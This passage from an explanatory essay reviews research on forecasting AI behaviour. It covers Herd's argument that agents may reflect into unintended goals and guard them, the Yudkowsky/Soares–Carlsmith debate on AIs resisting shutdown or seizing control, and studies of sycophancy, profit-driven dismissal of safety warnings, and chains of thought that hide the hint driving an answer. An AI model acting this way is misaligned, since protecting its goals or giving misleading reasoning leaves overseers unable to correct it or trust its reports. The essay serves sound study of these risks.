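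An approach that works for one model may also need adjusting for another. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that models broadly agreed on which training examples were harmful, but the most influential examples differed between model families and sizes. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) examines broad values instead of individual examples, and when training on some values will produce behaviour that reflects others.

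### A model that reasons about its own goals

All these forecasts concern how a model responds soon after reading a prompt. The alignment researcher Seth Herd has argued that a future model might also change its behaviour by thinking at length about what its goals are. His argument has five main premises:

1. Developers will build language models into agents that work on long tasks, reason through many steps and remember some of their conclusions.
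2. Such an agent will sometimes reason about its own highest goals.
3. Its training will not have determined what those goals are, because several different goals would produce the behaviour that its developers saw.
4. Its reasoning will take it to imagined situations unlike its training, where those goals recommend different actions.
5. It will be able to keep its conclusion and act on it later.

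If all five are true, an agent that behaved well throughout training and testing could settle on goals nobody intended. Herd does not claim to know that this will happen, and thinks both optimists and pessimists are too confident.

The first premise is the least controversial, since companies already sell agents that carry out long tasks and want them to remember more. The obvious objection to the second is that questioning a goal seems pointless, because an agent that wants to fetch coffee will not fetch it if it decides to want something else. Herd replies that the agent would be trying to understand its goal, which helps it succeed. An agent has to ask what each subtask is for, and he sees no clear distinction that would stop it from asking the same about the user's request.

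The closest experiment Herd found, by Lucassen and colleagues in 2024, tested whether GPT-4-generation models could move sensibly from a subtask back to the goal it served, but not whether they would question that goal. Herd also led Claude Opus 4.1 through the subject in one long conversation. The model produced many of his arguments but needed substantial prompting, so the conversation is weak evidence that a model would raise such questions unprompted.

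The third premise has the most experimental support, though that support is indirect. Experiments with models trained on insecure code or old bird names show that knowing a model's behaviour well in one area may not be enough to predict it elsewhere. But those datasets were deliberately narrow, whereas developers train models to be helpful and harmless in many different situations, which rules out many more possible goals. Herd accepts that the number of conceivable goals proves nothing, because training does not choose among them at random. He relies instead on a few plausible alternatives. A model that looks helpful might really tend to follow any suggestion in the preceding text, whoever wrote it. Or a concern to prevent harm might outweigh everything else, and an agent that imagined itself in charge might use it to justify forcing people to be safe.

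Ben did on a small scale what the fourth premise describes when he thought of the night-shift nurses and gave up a general statement. When Herd reviewed the evidence in September 2025, nobody had tested whether language models revise their goals in this way. Models can behave unexpectedly in long exchanges. Anthropic reported that in about 13% of certain tests, Claude Opus 4 drifted within 50 turns into what the company called a "spiritual bliss" state, even though it had been given other tasks. But the model was not reasoning about its goals, and the report doesn't show that they changed.

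If Herd's fifth premise is true, a single unusual chain of thought would matter much more, because an agent with a memory could carry the conclusion into later tasks. The agent might even protect the conclusion. If it decides that one goal is the most important, it has a reason to prevent later reasoning from replacing that goal, though this too was untested.

Developers might block the argument at several points. They could train agents not to reconsider their goals, or monitor the agents' written reasoning, if it reflects how the agents reach decisions. Training on long tasks already discourages an agent from switching goals halfway. Herd expects this pressure to be only just strong enough to prevent switching during training, because it stops once the agent no longer switches, and later situations may give the agent stronger reasons to do so.

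### Whether reflection would correct bad goals

In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, published on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an agent can judge its preferences only by using the preferences it already has. They therefore do not expect an intelligent agent that finds odd goals in itself to correct them, even if it understands what its developers wanted.

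They compare training to human evolution, which favoured whatever spread people's genes. People who learn this reflect on what they care about and decide that they would rather love a few children than spend their lives donating sperm or eggs. Likewise, an AI that understood its developers' intentions would have no reason to adopt them unless it already cared about them.

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish changing a goal from correcting a false belief. Accurate predictions help with almost any goal, so an agent has a reason to fix its mistakes about the world. But an agent that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall has no similar reason to change its goal, because when it reflects, it sees that pursuing the goal leads to the giant cheesecakes it wants. They also think the outcome of reflection could depend on small accidents. Some people they know trace their adult outlook to one thought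 they had at the age of five, six or seven, and are not sure they would have had it on another day.

The argument that an agent will endorse its goals when it judges them by those same goals applies to good goals as well. An agent that cared mainly about people would use that concern to judge its other preferences, and would probably keep it. The pessimistic conclusion therefore needs a further premise, that training leaves an AI with strange preferences, or with good ones too weak to survive reflection. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this premise. They expect an agent to discard an impulse such as curiosity if the agent is not attached to that impulse and can calculate directly which questions are worth investigating.

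The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote his reply shortly before joining Anthropic, doubts that today's methods produce minds as strange as this. Evolution could not have made early humans care about spreading their genes as such, because they had no concept of genes. Language models, however, acquire concepts such as honesty and harm early in training, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Carlsmith thinks that knowing what honesty means makes a model more likely to become honest in later training, though it does not guarantee this. He points out that fairly simple methods have produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to new situations. He argues that people who treat a model's strange behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard should also count the many cases in which models behave well.

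Carlsmith nevertheless finds it plausible that the motivations of current models are quite alien and that this will persist in more powerful ones. His main disagreement is about how much that matters. He accepts that an AI with slightly wrong long-term aims would be disastrous if it pursued them with enough power. But he wants developers to build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to deceive people, to resist being shut down or to seize control. Such an AI could have imperfect or even non-human values, as long as it refused in the dangerous situations it actually met, just as an image classifier can be reliable enough to use even though it makes mistakes no human would make.

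This reduces what a forecaster has to predict. For Yudkowsky and Soares, a good outcome depends on everything a powerful agent would eventually want, while for Carlsmith it depends on whether the agent would refuse certain actions. Predicting those refusals is still not easy. Carlsmith concedes that an agent with some long-term aims might find a harmful plan that its refusals don't cover, and that alien motivations make it harder to predict how an AI will behave in a new case. He also calls it extremely dangerous to rely on the refusals of AIs that are smarter than people and have alien motivations.

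Emergent misalignment gives some support to both sides. The fine-tuned models behaved like familiar villains, which fits Carlsmith's view that models learn human concepts and that most of their misbehaviour so far has been recognisably human. But 6,000 examples of bad code were enough to override good behaviour on subjects unrelated to the code, so good behaviour that has spread widely may still be easy to undo. None of these experiments tested whether a model would still refuse harmful requests after thinking for a long time about why it refuses them. Herd has proposed similar experiments, which would prompt models to reason about their goals and measure how their statements and behaviour change.

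## Whether language models reason towards a favoured conclusion

Nobody knows whether a language model wishes for anything. It is easier to study whether something other than the evidence pushes a model's reasoning towards one conclusion and shapes the reasons it gives. Models are in one respect easier to test for this than people, because a researcher can put the same question to the same model twice, change only what might act as a motive, and start the second attempt with no memory of the first. To find out whether Anna's doubts about emissions were motivated, an observer would need to know how she would have reasoned if she had campaigned against the charge.

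### What could act as a motive

Three things could play the part that a directional motive plays in a person:

- Models learn from text by people who argue for their own side, so they may imitate the bias along with the language. In that case, cues that bias people should bias an ordinary model in the same pattern, even if nobody has given it a side.
- A prompt can assign a persona, such as a conservative voter, or a goal, such as making money for a company. The evidence to look for is a model that judges identical material differently under opposite assignments, by more than a change in its starting beliefs would explain.
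- Rewards in training may favour certain conclusions. To show this, researchers could reward two copies of a model for opposite behaviour, then check whether each copy finds reasons for what earned the reward, even when its instructions now favour the reverse.

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) report that when training rewards a model for conduct that conflicts with principles it is later instructed to follow, the model comes to write reasoning that excuses the conduct.

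### Human experiments repeated on models

In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models imitate human motivated reasoning by repeating four political experiments from 2013–2016 on ten models. In one of the original experiments, Americans read about a 2007 energy law. Those told beforehand that they would have to justify their party affiliation agreed with their party more. Others were told they would have to justify their opinion of the law, which was meant to strengthen their motive to be accurate, but their opinions did not change. The other experiments varied factors such as how divided the parties were over oil drilling, or whether a text cast political doubt on fracking research.

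The models received the same texts and questions, at least 44 times for each version. Pate and colleagues then checked whether the versions that raised or lowered support among people had the same effect on the models. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is 1 if two groups rank all the versions in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The highest value was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law, and the lowest was −0.26. Only three of the 22 values were both positive and statistically significant. Pate and colleagues conclude that models without a persona do not reproduce human motivated reasoning.

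There should have been 40 values, but models often declined to give an opinion, and the researchers left out any model that did so too often in a given experiment. Refusals depended partly on the prompt. In the energy experiment, Claude 3 Haiku refused often only when the prompt mentioned justifying a party affiliation, which is the version of the prompt that matters most for detecting a motive.

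The comparison also measures the models' ability to judge arguments. One of the original experiments varied the strength of the arguments, and most of the models did not reliably rate the strong arguments above the weak ones. A model that misjudges arguments will respond differently from people whether or not it favours a conclusion. Warning a model that it will have to justify its party affiliation is also unlikely to motivate it, because it has no party. The results are good evidence against using these models in place of people in such experiments, but weaker evidence that the models' reasoning is unbiased.

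### Belief bias without a wish

One human bias does appear in models that have no persona. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) was an early report that models, like people, reason better when the logical answer is also the believable one. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured this effect with 1,280 syllogisms about things such as labradors, dogs and cats. The table shows how often one of their models accepted each kind of conclusion, alongside the figures for the students Evans and colleagues tested in 1983.

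| Conclusion | Students | Qwen2.5-32B, answer only | Qwen2.5-32B, with a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and believable | 92% | 100% | 99% |
| Valid but unbelievable | 46% | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid but believable | 92% | 33% | 13% |
| Invalid and unbelievable | 8% | 2% | 0% |

The model's bias resembles the students', but believability affected the students much more when the argument was invalid and the model slightly more when the argument was valid. Writing out a chain of thought removed most of the bias in this model and nearly all of it in another, Qwen3-14B.

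Bertolazzi and colleagues also found a likely cause inside the models. They subtracted a model's average internal state when it judged arguments invalid from its average state when it judged them valid, which gave a direction for validity. They found a direction for truth in the same way, using single statements. The two directions overlapped heavily, while a direction for harmless requests hardly overlapped with the validity direction. Adding the truth direction to a model's internal state changed its judgements about whether arguments were valid. Models in which the two directions overlapped more also tended to show more belief bias. So a model can favour believable conclusions because it partly confuses truth with validity, even if it has no wish to reach those conclusions.

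Estimates of how common the bias is depend on the test. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) found it in 12 of 14 models. On average, the models were about 11 percentage points more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. The gap was under 2 points for the four most accurate models and 47 points for the worst case, Llama 3.2 3B.

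The larger gaps are probably misleading. Half of the 160 syllogisms used nonsense words, and Poddar and colleagues counted their conclusions as unbelievable. As a result, most arguments in the "agree" group were invalid and most in the "conflict" group were valid. A program that called every argument invalid would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, a gap of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B came close to this, since it accepted only 16% of the valid arguments. The small gaps are more trustworthy, because a model that is right 99% of the time can show little bias.

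Researchers now treat belief bias as a fault to remove. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry in a competition that scored programs on their accuracy and on how little believability affected their answers.

### Personas and assigned goals

*Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (Dash and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the replication. Dash and colleagues gave models traits such as a political affiliation or a gender. Pate and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that personas can bias models in ways that resemble motivated reasoning.

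The two results are compatible because the experiments changed different things. Dash and colleagues assigned the model a side, and the model was trained on a great deal of text in which people on each side argue. The replication mostly assigned no side and added cues that work on people who already have one. A model can respond to "you are a conservative" without responding to a reminder of a loyalty it was not assigned.

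This explanation is incomplete, because Pate and colleagues also gave some of the models demographic personas and repeated the experiment on fracking and carbon nanotubes, and the answers still did not follow the human pattern. Perhaps a person's age and sex suggest no particular view of nanotubes, so these personas supplied no favoured conclusion. Or personas may change a model's initial view but not how it responds to what it then reads.

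In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) provide some support for the second possibility. They assigned left-wing, centrist and right-wing personas to five models and asked for opinions on news events with evidence for both sides. The personas accounted for 11% to 25% of the variation in how far left or right the answers were, but at most 1.3% of the variation in how far a user's opinion or identity then moved the answers.

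It is hard to tell whether a persona that acts in this way is reasoning towards a favoured conclusion or has a different prior, and Little showed the same difficulty for a person's wishes. Someone who tells a model to answer as a conservative has arguably asked it to adopt a conservative's beliefs, and those beliefs can justify a different reading of the same evidence. Thaler's design would be a better test, because each message concerns the reader's own median guess and so carries no information about its source. If a conservative persona put more trust in the messages that suit conservatives, its starting beliefs could not easily explain the difference.

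An assigned goal avoids part of this problem, because it need not come with any beliefs about the facts. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, So (2026) had eight models review documents for a fictional manufacturer. Each document contained an ambiguous warning sign and a reassuring explanation from one of the company's experts. In one, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters but were still below the level the company had to report. Some prompts added that the model's main objective was to maximise profit, and that it should neither escalate routine matters nor miss serious ones.

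With the profit objective, the models accepted the reassuring explanation 6.8 percentage points more often and recommended telling the board in 60.5% of cases, down from 74.4%. The models acknowledged the risk in nearly all of their chains of thought in both versions, but the share with a financial reason for escalating the problem fell from 56% to 46%, and the share with a financial reason for dismissing it rose from 24% to 36%. This looks much like Kunda's account, in which people reach the conclusion they want if they can find a reasonable justification for it.

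The models may have recommended fewer reports to the board only to obey the objective, since reports cost money. The stronger evidence is that they also rated the same problem as less severe, which So interprets as the objective changing what they perceived. But the ratings are only what the models wrote, and by "severe" they could have meant severe for the company's profits.

A follow-up that tested four of the models with other objectives, and without the warning about escalating routine matters, raises another doubt. Asking for "sound business judgment" had about the same effect as asking for profit, so the models may have been responding to a businesslike tone more than to a goal. A safety objective made no measurable difference, although a model that reasoned towards whatever goal it was given should have become more cautious. The effect also varied widely between models. In the main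 experiment, it exceeded 15 points for two of the eight models but was very small for three, from Alibaba, Google and Anthropic.

### Agreement with the user

Models also adapt their conclusions to the person they are answering, which researchers call sycophancy. Fu and colleagues separated two causes of it in 13 models. Some prompts included a user's opinion about the news event without indicating who the user was. Others gave the user's political type, such as "Committed Conservatives", but no opinion. A panel of three models, two of which were among the 13, scored each answer from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right).

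| Model | Effect of the user's opinion | Effect of the user's identity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10.3 | 4.6 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | −5.2 | 15.8 |

Each figure is the distance between the model's answers to right-wing and left-wing users. Kimi-K2.5 moved away from the opinions that users expressed, but moved further than almost any other model towards the opinions it predicted for people of their type. When a committed conservative expressed a left-wing opinion, Kimi-K2.5's answer still shifted 6.9 points to the right. Across the 13 models, those that responded more to stated opinions tended to respond less to information about the type of person the user was, so a forecaster who had tested a model only with stated opinions might badly misjudge what it would tell a user whose politics it had been given.

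The user's opinion also changed which facts the models mentioned. According to the judges, 9% of answers left out one side's facts or arguments when the prompt said nothing about the user. That rose to 20% when the user gave only an identity, 28% when the user gave only an opinion, and 39% when the user gave both. Answers to users who gave only an identity therefore shifted politically but often still looked balanced.

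Leaving out awkward facts is typical of motivated reasoning, but speechwriters also do it for their clients. The prompts that described the user stated that the analysis was for that person, which could have acted as a request to tailor the answer. The scores are also approximate, since the judges' ratings agreed only moderately with human ratings of a sample of 100 answers. Fu and colleagues therefore show that a reader cannot predict the model's conclusion from the news event alone, but they do not show that the model favours pleasing people.

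### Reasons written for an answer already chosen

When a model writes its reasoning before its answer, a reader might hope to predict the answer from the reasoning. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) tested whether the reasoning reveals what determines the answer. They gave three small models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with a hint favouring one option. The hint was a remark that an expert had chosen that option, a label marking it as correct, or an earlier reply that made it look as though the model had already chosen it.

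Mirtaheri and Belkin call a model's response motivated if the model switches from its original answer to the one the hint favours, resistant if it keeps its original answer despite the hint, and aligned if the hint favours the answer it would have given anyway. Among the hints, the faked earlier reply changed the most answers and the label changed the fewest. Hints changed answers more often on common-sense questions than on algebra problems. In many of the motivated cases, the chain of thought contained arguments for the hinted option but no mention of the hint.

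To study those cases, the researchers trained probes, which are small programs that make predictions from a model's activations, the numbers it calculates as it processes text. Before the model had written any reasoning, a probe could predict whether the hint would change the answer. Given one case where the hint would change the answer and one where it would not, the probe correctly identified which was which between 65% and 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

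These early probes distinguished motivated responses from aligned ones about as well as GPT-5 nano, another language model, which was given the whole chain of thought. Probes applied to the activations after the model had finished reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano. In one model, a probe could identify the hinted option almost perfectly at the start of the reasoning, hardly better than chance in the middle, and almost perfectly again near the end, although the text never mentioned the hint.

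Predicting an answer from an early signal does not prove that the signal causes the answer. Two other experiments provide better evidence by changing the signal. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that researchers could read a model's final answer from its activations before it began to reason, and could change the answer by altering those activations. When they pushed a model towards a wrong answer, it sometimes invented false premises to support that answer, sometimes drew a conclusion that did not follow from its premises, and often did both. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment on a model's decision whether to use a tool, such as a search program. Altering the activations reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the chain of thought often gave reasons for the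 new decision rather than against it.

A good argument for B therefore does not show that the model would choose B without the hint. A forecaster who reads only the argument would expect the same answer next time and could easily be wrong. Anna's case posed the same difficulty, because her new premises implied her new conclusion by the time anyone interviewed her. With a model, the forecaster can simply remove the suspected influence and ask again. That works only if the forecaster can guess what the influence was, and nobody can think of every detail in a long prompt that might act as a hint.

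Written reasoning can still change a model's answer. It greatly reduced belief bias in the syllogism experiments, so it must have changed many answers there. An early signal that allows a correct ranking 65–82% of the time also leaves many cases undecided. Stated reasons are probably most informative when each step is easy to check and the model cannot easily make a wrong answer look right. This may be why hints changed fewer answers in algebra.

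### Whether "motivated" is the right word

One might object that in all these experiments "motivated" describes what a model writes, not what it wants. This objection is strongest against Mirtaheri and Belkin's definition, which requires only that the answer change to match the hint. A student who changes her answer after hearing that an expert chose B may simply want to be right, since an expert's opinion is evidence. If she then explains B without mentioning the expert, her explanation is misleading, but she isn't guilty of wishful thinking.

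Howe and Carroll distinguish unfaithful reasoning from motivated reasoning. A chain of thought is unfaithful if it does not report how the model reached its answer. Reasoning is motivated if it works towards a desired outcome by stressing the reasons for it and playing down the reasons against. A model could report its reasoning perfectly and still be motivated, because the reasoning it reports may be one-sided. If a model uses a hint without mentioning it, its explanation is therefore incomplete, but further evidence is needed to show that a favoured conclusion directed its reasoning.

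Asking a language model what it wants is unlikely to show whether it reasons towards a favoured conclusion. Its answers may not predict its later behaviour, and people are not fully reliable about their own motives either. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore compares what five models report about their motivation with how they behave on tasks such as programming and creative writing.

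Psychologists cannot observe wishes directly, so they infer them from behaviour, and the term "motivated reasoning" could be applied to language models in the same way. By that standard, a model would have a directional motive if some lasting state kept pushing it towards one conclusion, whatever the evidence, and it found new justifications as the old ones failed. This definition is reasonable and does not require the model to feel anything, but most of the experiments have not shown that a model meets it. A hint or a persona lasts only as long as the prompt that contains it, and few of the experiments let a model defend its conclusion again after its first argument had failed. A tendency that comes from rewards in training fits the definition best, because the model carries it from one conversation to the next.

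The distinction matters in practice, even to someone who doubts that models want anything. If a profit objective in the prompt makes a model dismiss safety warnings, the company can delete that objective and test the model again. If the tendency comes from training, deleting the objective will not remove it, and the model may also explain away an added instruction to be careful.
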